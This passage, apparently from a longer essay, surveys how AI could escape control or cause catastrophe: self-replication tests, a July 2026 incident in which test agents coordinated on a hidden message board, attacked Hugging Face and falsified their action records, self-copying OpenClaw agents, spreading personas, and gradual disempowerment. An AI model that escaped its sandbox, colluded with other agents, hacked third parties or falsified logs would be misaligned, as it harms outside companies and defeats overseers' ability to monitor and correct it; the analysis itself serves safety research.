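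Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the argument no longer applies. Anyone can download the model, so it can spread without stealing its own weights, and the developer can't retrain or recall the copies. Each copy normally runs only because some person started it, and that person can stop it, so this falls short of full escape. But nobody can stop all the copies. Safety then depends on the model being unable or disinclined to do serious harm, or on people being able to defend themselves against it.

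### Whether models can copy themselves

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, is the baseline for measuring an AI's ability to copy itself. It divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, getting the money or computing power to run them, and keeping them running while people try to regain control. It tests these abilities with 86 tasks of 20 kinds, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

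The best model tested in *RepliBench*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent tries has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. The models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they failed to fake their way through the identity checks that banks use and struggled to set up copies that would last. The paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly.

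The AI Security Institute claims only that a model probably can't replicate on its own if it can't do all of the tasks. A model that passes them all might still fail to combine them into a full replication. Some scores may have been too low, because models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, or refused to continue after noticing they were in a simulation.

In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported on tests of the whole sequence, in which agents had to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model with public weights, copied itself in 6% to 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in up to 33%. A successful copy could go on to attack another machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 33%, but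 they were copying Qwen's weights. The experiment didn't test whether they could get at their own weights, which are on their developers' servers. Palisade had also deliberately made the target computers easy to break into.

Whether a self-copying program spreads depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy that attacks four machines makes 1.3 new copies on average, so the number of copies grows. If it attacks only two, it makes about 0.7 and the outbreak dies out. Even at 6%, a copy that attacks 17 machines makes slightly more than one new copy on average. A program with a low success rate can therefore still spread if failed attempts don't hinder the program. On well-defended computers, the success rate would be lower and failures would be more likely to alert someone.

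In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could spread through cheap household gadgets without using data centres. They found that models with up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, though in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman projected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match this performance by the end of 2026, and that small self-copying models might be possible soon afterwards.

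A model that copies itself onto other people's devices would probably spread slowly, doubling in number every few days. If nothing interrupts it, one copy that doubles every three days becomes about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. If people remove more than half the copies in each three-day period, the number shrinks. That could be hard, because there would be no central point at which to switch the copies off, and few people check whether devices such as their televisions are running a language model.

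The four abilities in RepliBench are thus necessary only for some kinds of self-copying. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the models concerned are cheap and freely available, so they don't have to break out of a secure data centre. A model that runs on hijacked devices also doesn't need to rent a computer or pass an identity check. A company whose model fails identity checks has therefore ruled out only one way for it to spread.

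None of these results comes close to showing that a self-copying AI could end humanity. The AI Security Institute says the possible harm ranges from the nuisance of a nasty spam bot to costly cyberattacks. A model that fits on a television box is far weaker than the leading systems, and a million copies of it might be no better at a hard problem than one. The results do show that an AI could become impossible to switch off long before it could take over anything.

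### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious escape so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Many used an especially persistent model that OpenAI had built for research and did not intend to release.

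*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness they named couldn't be used to break in. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this as a message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

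Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read a published description of the test, which led them to think the scorer would check *how* they had got the flags. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. Some searched for clues on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and by 11 July about 700 had joined an attack on the company. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

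According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. Some also copied private test data into a public collection. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or products.

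This effort gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag. The agents could have passed days earlier with the flags they already had.

As far as anyone can tell, the agents in this incident broke out because they were stuck on a test, not because they wanted to be free or had plans for the next decade. A developer could therefore succeed in giving its models only short-term aims and still see them escape, and an escape is weak evidence that a model has long-term aims. The agents' aim also limited what they did with their access. They looked for information about a scorer, and became less interested in Hugging Face when they found little of use there. In Sourbut's terms, they broke out and broke in, but did not fully escape.

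The agents were still running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have shut them down. When a large number of runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, the attack lost all its main coordinators and activity fell sharply. But OpenAI didn't begin deliberately stopping the runs until 19 July, eleven days after the message board appeared. One of its teams had seen an agent use an earlier board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in July didn't know how significant that was. OpenAI has programs that monitor its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

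The agents also falsified entries in at least 96 of the records, making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, though the researchers warn that they could have missed subtler ones. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans rather than the automatic scorer. But a record falsified to deceive the scorer also misleads any person who reads it.

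The agents cooperated more than one might expect, given that each copy had its own test to pass. Some risked their own chances of passing by joining experiments that gathered information for the rest. They often had little to lose, because the agents recruiting them looked for ones that had almost run out of time or already expected the scorer to disqualify them. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% soon joined it. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

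People disagree about how much the episode shows. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent powerful hacking tools and let it run unmonitored for days. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, considers the episode the clearest warning so far that AI is nearing the point where it could be catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI's tests partly support Newport. In those tests, adding the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

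But carelessness doesn't explain why the agents attacked a company without instructions to do so, and similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. Scientific American reported in August that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge for the AI Security Institute. We also shouldn't assume that every developer will always be careful.

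### When people hand over control

An AI doesn't have to escape to gain power if people give it power. *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 MIRI essay that gives its author's views rather than the institute's, argues that humans "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". Companies routinely connected their AIs to the open internet because it made their products more useful, although some safety researchers had assumed that no one would do this with a very capable AI.

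According to the essay, this will probably continue with power grids, finance and other important systems. In 2016 Google used AI to cool its servers with 40% less energy. Gains like that soon become standard, and then nobody wants to give them up. People also tend to give important work to the best AI they can get. So by the time an AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will probably already be running a good part of the economy.

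Competition discourages firms from using AI carefully. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that tries to understand every trade the AI recommends before making it, while the other simply follows the AI's advice. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

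A hypothetical example shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose the AI recommends 2,000 trades a day, of which 60% gain $1,000 and 40% lose $1,000. The firm that makes them all earns an average of $400,000 a day. Its careful rival can study only 20 trades a day. Even if its analysts spot every bad one, it makes an average of 12 good trades and earns $12,000.

Suppose an unchecked AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of causing a disaster that costs $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 million a day, so society would be better off if the firm checked the trades. But a firm worth $100 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a day, and it still makes far more money by not checking. The rest of the loss falls on other people. Likewise, a company has no more to lose financially from human extinction than from its own bankruptcy.

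The example leaves out a sensible compromise, in which a third firm makes all 2,000 trades and its analysts study a random 20 of them afterwards. If one trade a day revealed a problem the analysts would recognise, they would have a 1% chance of finding it each day and a 63% chance of finding at least one within 100 trading days. This would cost the firm little more than the analysts' salaries. It could catch slow fraud, but it would not help against a single sudden disaster or a scheme the analysts couldn't understand. The essay's author thinks a superintelligence's plans would often be beyond human understanding, since people would be using it for problems they couldn't solve themselves.

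The MIRI essay also argues that shutting AI down gets harder as people come to rely on it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so the country voluntarily dimmed its lights for a minute instead. By the essay's figures, the 2003 New York blackout led to as many as 90 deaths, and the 2021 Texas grid failure led to about 700. A government that proposed causing similar disruption to shut down AI would have to convince people who doubted the danger, and other governments would have to agree.

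It gives the example of a hospital where AI raises the number of lives saved each week from 100 to 200. Saving 100 was normal before the hospital adopted AI, but removing the AI now means letting 100 patients a week die whom the hospital could have saved. With each better system, removal means more deaths, while experts continue to disagree about whether the danger justifies accepting them.

### Dependence and control

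People can depend on something without being under its control, as a hospital depends on electricity. Unlike electricity, an AI that makes decisions can be in charge, but a harmful outcome still requires it to use its position against people. *Takeover Not Required* deliberately leaves aside why an AI would have goals that are bad for humans. It gives good reasons to think that an AI with such goals wouldn't have to seize power, but no good reason to think that the AI running the power grid will have them.

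Depending on AI in general is also different from depending on one model. The essay points out that AI makes it cheaper to switch between software products. If the hospital can replace its AI with a rival that saves 190 patients a week, removing the bad one means 10 more deaths a week instead of 100. This works only if the rival is trustworthy. If every company trains its models in much the same way, the replacement may have the same fault.

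Institutions do withdraw technology that fails. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, although airlines had hundreds of them in service and the decision cost billions. Airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime. The case suggests that people can act decisively against a profitable technology once its failure is plain and they have an alternative. It gives less reason to expect such action if nobody notices the failure or nobody survives it.

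The Hugging Face incident prompted a similar response on a smaller scale. OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. This counts against the prediction that companies will always explain such warnings away. But the research model had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with perhaps 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate, and OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. Keeping Sol available may have been reasonable, given how much the safeguards on the public version reduced the behaviour, but it means the incident didn't test whether OpenAI would withdraw a product that millions of people use and pay for.

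### Which dangers depend on escape

An AI needs to escape if people know it is dangerous, agree that they want it gone and can manage without it. They will then switch it off unless it is running somewhere they can't reach. A small model that spreads through household gadgets is dangerous mainly because it has escaped. The same is true of an AI that needs years of secret preparation and whose plans would fail if its developer looked closely. If nobody has published the weights, good security around them is a strong defence in all these cases.

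An AI can be dangerous without escaping, but escape makes other dangers worse. Agents can attack companies and power stations over the internet while their weights stay in a data centre. If copies also exist elsewhere, finding the source no longer ends the attack. An AI that already has a lot of influence is also harder to remove if it has a backup. In these cases, escape prolongs the harm more than it increases its severity, so it could prevent people from recovering from a disaster they would otherwise have recovered from.

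An AI could cause some catastrophes without escaping, even in the broad sense of getting past a limit. An AI with authorised access to a laboratory could do irreversible harm within a day. An AI that people have asked to run factories, markets or weapons can use the powers it already has, and it doesn't need to hide if nobody is willing to accept the losses from removing it. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work, without any system having to break a rule. Users can also carry a chatbot's persona from one model to another by pasting text, without copying any weights. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still face all of these risks, because they depend on what people let the AI do and how closely they check it.

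## Catastrophe when people do the planning, or nobody does

Some catastrophes may require neither an escape nor an AI with bad aims. A person could do the planning and use an obedient AI as a tool. Companies and governments could stop looking after people once they no longer need them. Or programs and ideas could spread among AI systems because they tend to get copied. No AI plans a takeover in any of these cases, so if any of them could end humanity or permanently disempower it, catastrophe doesn't require long-term planning by an AI.

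### A person with a plan

In the usual paperclip story, the AI works out for itself that people are in its way, but a person could do the planning instead. Suppose an AI is superb at engineering, hacking and persuasion, but never sets itself a goal and has no idea what gaining power would bring. Some writers call this a "planning zombie", after the philosophers' zombie that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Its owner, who wants power, divides the work into jobs the AI can do, decides when to act and when to lie low, hides the project from the authorities, and runs more copies of the AI as her resources grow. If she succeeds, everyone else permanently loses control of the future, even though the AI never planned beyond its current job.

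Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Stuxnet, a computer worm with no aims of its own, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme in an attack that people had spent years planning.

One objection is that the woman and her AI together make up a planning agent with the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument requires, so the story only moves those traits from the machine to the person. That is true, and it preserves a weaker claim, that somebody has to plan. But a developer who tested this AI for long-term aims would find none, and might sell it to her. The remedies also differ, because police and courts know how to deal with human conspirators, who have to send instructions that someone might intercept, and one person can direct only a limited number of copies of an AI.

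The argument doesn't depend on the AI being unable to plan, which seems unlikely for a very capable AI by late 2026, when the leading systems can finish a week's work on their own. An AI that plans very well and whose only goal is to satisfy its current user would be an even better tool, because the owner could leave most of the planning to it too.

In the past, people who wanted this much power needed a lot of help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. An obedient AI doing this work would remove that check.

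The risk also depends on how many people have access to the tool. If each of them has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of trying to use it for mass murder, there will be about one attempt a century with 1,000 people and about ten a year with a million. Most attempts might fail, but there could be many of them, because software is far easier to copy than a nuclear weapon.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm, and 18% for centralised power and unfairly shared benefits. They thought mitigation could make these harms less severe, but still put the chances above 10%. These figures are for catastrophe in general, and most catastrophes would leave survivors.

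Someone who seeks power usually wants to stay alive and have people to rule, so this route is more likely to lead to disempowerment than to extinction. Extinction could still follow if the planner wanted everyone dead, or started a conflict they couldn't contain.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, points out that a civilisation that is bad at strategy could lose its future even if no better planner ever challenged it. It might build some hugely destructive technology, or fail to stop others from building it. Dai worries more about dangers that are harder to see. AI might damage people's minds or values, or people might build AIs that are very persuasive but bad at philosophy, and so never find out what they ought to value. Dai agrees it is lucky that AI with human-like skills wasn't a long-term planner from the start, but asks how people are using the extra time.

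This is a good argument that a catastrophe doesn't require a plan, because nobody in it plans the disaster. It is less useful as a forecast, since it doesn't show that any particular mistake is likely, and people could make some of these mistakes without AI. AI might make them more likely by speeding up invention. If it compressed fifty years of discoveries into five, governments would have a tenth of the time to notice a dangerous discovery and agree on what to do.

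### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems depend on human work and thought, so they function worse if people are neglected too badly. The second reason is easy to underestimate because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

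A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because she earns money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. An AI that was better than people at nearly all mental work would leave them much less other work to do.

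The change could happen one sensible decision at a time. A company replaces some of its staff with AI, which works day and night, can be copied, and requires no minimum wage or payroll taxes. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business. Young people and employers both see less point in training for jobs that may disappear, so the next replacement is easier. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

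In a simple model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every job. So a decade of rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

States could change in a similar way. A government funded by taxes on its citizens needs them to be productive, and it needs soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be similar, and if AI also did its policing, it would have less to fear from a mutiny or an uprising. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft the laws and explain them.

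Culture is the least obvious case. Harmful ideas have always been limited by their need for living people to pass them on, so a sect that tells its members to stop eating soon dies out. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread among machines however much it harmed humans. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now reproduce the character in models from other companies.

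Attempts to fix one of these systems can weaken another. If wages disappeared, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. If the state protected citizens from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that money on lobbying.

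None of this requires an AI to seek power, and each system could do exactly what its owner asked. In that respect the argument goes further than the MIRI essay *Takeover Not Required*, in which people hand power to an AI whose goals are bad for them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In an invented example of the relative kind, nearly all production serves people at first, but the economy then grows by 20% a year while the part that serves people grows by 3%. After 30 years, people are about 2.4 times as rich, but only about 1% of the economy serves them. They might be comfortable and still have almost no say in what happens next.

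In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. Suppose that AI-run businesses also compete for land and energy, and bid up the price of necessities by 6% a year. After 30 years, people's incomes have more than doubled, but they can afford only about 42% as much of these necessities as before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive.

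### Whether people would let it happen

Tom Davidson objects, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that people would lose their wages but not their property. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the humans who own the AIs and other assets. If AIs do earn something, governments can tax it. The rich would get much richer, and most other people might lose their influence, but humanity as a whole would still be in charge. The interviewer Rob Wiblin made much the same point to David Duvenaud, a co-author of Kulveit's paper, when he suggested that people aren't really losing income if they own and operate all the AIs.

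Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so this solution relies more heavily on the state. People can also own something in name but have no say over it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say over how to spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has hardly any control over them.

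A reader pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual slide. The example does show that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that people can lose power without noticing.

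The same reader thought persuasion was a better parallel, because witty commoners convinced some of the kings and aristocrats who read them that commoners should have more power. AI writers might persuade people to hand power to AI. But Louis XVI's court put up with Voltaire's opinions because few of the writers who agreed with the court were as funny. With AI, even a group that paid for only 1% of the content might make its side nearly as entertaining as the other.

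Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would let themselves lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their systems, if honest, would warn them. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI does what its developers want, yet every human loses power, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answered a similar objection with an example in which several local governments are in an arms race, and each has a brilliant AI diplomat that faithfully represents it. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make threats that can't be withdrawn, and the governments with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick. The author wasn't sure which would happen,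 and said it depended mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means, since calling an AI aligned doesn't settle who keeps power. A government's AI could serve the state as an institution, and the state's leaders might end up merely approving what it recommends. Or it could serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into something like a dictatorship.

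Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual accounts include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that holds it back. People who see a threat to their jobs or way of life organise, protest and vote. Even expecting a threat changes what they do, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden changes of direction, possibly before very advanced AI arrives.

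This is a good reason to doubt that humanity would become irrelevant without resisting. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. A general strike can stop a country that runs on human labour, but not one that runs on machines. If wages rise before they collapse, workers may not get angry until they have lost their leverage. Conflict could also push governments to automate their armies faster.

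Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", but their argument is much stronger for loss of control than for extinction. Keeping everyone fed would cost a tiny fraction of a vastly larger economy. People would die out only if those running the economy were unwilling or unable to spare even that. Davidson finds it hard to believe that people would not see this coming and try to stop it. It is easier to imagine a world in which people live fairly well but can no longer change anything important.

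### Programs and ideas that spread by selection

The flu virus adapts without planning. Some versions happen to spread better than others, so the next season's viruses mostly descend from those. Anything that gets copied with small changes can adapt this way, including a piece of text that AI systems or their users pass on.

In 2025 Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez's account of the search, describes a pattern that was almost absent before January 2025 and common from April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users would introduce the chatbot's new persona, post its long manifestos about spirals and consciousness, and sometimes stop writing their own posts. Many also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and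 "spores", files that let the same persona continue in another conversation or model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

These posts and prompts exist, and some of the prompts have the effects their users claim. Lopez's explanation is more speculative. Lopez thinks that the personas act in their own interests and that most are parasites, because they reinforce their users' false beliefs, although some users seem to have benefited. But the personas' spread doesn't show that they have interests, since people also spread chain letters and fashions, which have none. We also don't know how common the pattern was, because Lopez searched for such accounts instead of sampling users at random. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o in late March triggered the pattern, but the evidence is mainly the timing.

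*Persona Parasitology* offers a way to think about this without assuming that the personas plan. It argues that a pattern of information spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona could be sincerely friendly and still belong to a pattern that harms people, because the pattern's success depends on whether it gets copied. A pattern that relies on a long relationship with one user does better if that user stays well. One that spreads by getting text into the training data of future models needs the user only until the text is online, and one that passes directly between AIs doesn't need users at all.

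The essay predicted that distinct strains would develop by late 2026, some suited to private relationships and others to public forums. According to the essay, if the personas still looked much alike by then, that would be evidence against strong selection. Checking the prediction would require a systematic count of cases, which Lopez's search did not provide.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes a version that could spread without users. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, turns a language model into an agent that can work on its own. A set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The agent sends its questions to a model a company hosts, so it can copy itself without copying any weights. A large model's weights might fill a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the text files.

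In the essay's example, Alice asks her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, uploads its files and starts the second agent. This is harmless, but an agent that nobody was watching could copy itself in the same way. Each agent would change slightly whenever it added a note to its own files. The agents best at finding money and avoiding removal would leave the most copies, even if none of them intended to.

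That last part is a prediction. The essay compares the threat to computer viruses and argues that such agents are unlikely to endanger humanity. Hosting companies could shut down their servers, model providers could refuse their requests, and payment companies could block their transactions. An agent could get around some of this by using cryptocurrency or a model with public weights. Even ordinary malware can be hard to eradicate. Police from eight countries took down the Emotet network in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

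In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread from one AI agent to another. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and told one to hold a certain belief and spread it through messages. A language model rewrote these instructions over many generations, starting each time from the versions that had spread best. The researchers counted an agent as infected if the notes it kept for itself clearly argued for the belief.

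Concern for whales spread among agents based on several models, and in one run the agents set up a project to preserve whale sounds. Belief in AI supremacy spread less widely, catching on among agents using Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs spread much less when they had to pass through one agent to reach the others, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

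The successful instructions repeatedly mentioned consciousness, resonance and echoes, whatever belief they expressed. Lopez found similar language, so models may associate these themes with ideas that spread. The experiment shows that selection can produce contagious text. But the researchers chose what to select for and supplied the first infected agent, so the results don't show how often such text arises on its own.

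Selection could do more damage in the work of building new AI, even if no system plans it, because each generation of models increasingly helps to train the next. Suppose in each generation 5% of good work goes wrong by accident and starts to produce more bad work, while developers find and fix 20% of the bad work. The bad share will settle at 20%, where the amount going wrong (5% of 80%) equals the amount being fixed (20% of 20%). If developers fix only 5%, it will settle at 50%.

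EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a more detailed model of this process. Under its central assumptions, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of all AI work on building AI, well above the 10% it treats as high risk. Halving the rate of accidents brings the share to just under 10%. In the runs that go badly, people lose control steadily rather than handing it over at a single moment. However, EleutherAI modelled all misbehaviour as reproducing itself, which it says is not true today. If only a fraction of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share stays small.

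Governments have begun to think about such cases. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants practised advising the president on AI agents that were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure "without known motives". The exercise was not a forecast, but it shows why motives might matter little in a crisis, since officials would have to restore power and communications whether or not the agents had any.

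Selection also has limits that a planner might overcome. It favours whatever spreads now, even when a loss today would bring a larger gain next year. Agents need servers, electricity and usually someone else's model, and companies replace their models every few months. A pattern that killed the people who kept the servers running would also destroy itself. It couldn't avoid this by planning ahead, but it would probably run out of computers before it could kill everyone.

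### RAND's four requirements for extinction

RAND also carried out one of the few studies to ask in detail how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a disaster that left enough people to rebuild the population.

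They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. They thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, because people live in too many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team still judged a man-made pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, though the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction, but much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable.

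Vermeer writes that none of these extinctions could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to bring about. The team concluded that an AI could succeed only if it aimed to cause extinction, controlled the necessary physical systems, could get human help and hide what it was doing, and could keep going without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarizes the result: AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but it could still cause great devastation.

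This is a serious challenge to all three routes, which mostly lack the first requirement:

| RAND's requirement | A person supplies the plan | Gradual disempowerment | Spread by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim to cause extinction | Only if the person has it, and few do | Nobody has it | Nobody has it |
| Control of key physical systems | The person may own them or take them over | AI runs them with permission | Rare, unless the copies get into systems that control machinery |
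| Human help and concealment | The planner is human, but must hide from others | People help willingly, and there is nothing to hide | Some users help, and others may not notice |
| Operation without people | Only if machines can already run everything | It may develop as machines replace workers | The copies depend on servers that people maintain |

The study is weaker evidence that all four are necessary. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar methods. Even a perfect analysis of three scenarios couldn't rule out a fourth. The team also asked how an AI might succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it is not surprising that this aim appears on the list.

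People have wiped out other species without trying to. Passenger pigeons died out because hunters killed them for meat and money and loggers cut down the forests where they nested. An AI that covered the land with power stations could likewise kill people, even if their deaths were not its goal.

But people are much harder to wipe out than pigeons, because they can store food, move to the poles and work out what is killing them. RAND's point about survivors still matters, because a side effect would kill everyone only if it reached every place where people could live and continued after their societies had collapsed. A war or an industrial accident would probably stop too soon, since the people and factories keeping it going would be gone.

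Gradual disempowerment could meet this condition if it ended in an economy that ran and repaired itself and kept taking land and energy from the remaining people. No one would have to want them dead, as long as nobody with power cared enough to spare them. RAND's fourth requirement therefore seems harder to do without than its first, at least for a slow extinction. Today's economy is nowhere near meeting it, because machines still depend on people to mine materials, build chips and repair power lines.

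Disempowering humanity requires much less than causing its extinction. It doesn't require an intent to kill anyone or machines that can run without people, since people would still be there to maintain them. A ruler with obedient AI, or an economy that had stopped responding to most people's needs, could keep those people powerless while they continued to repair the electrical grid.
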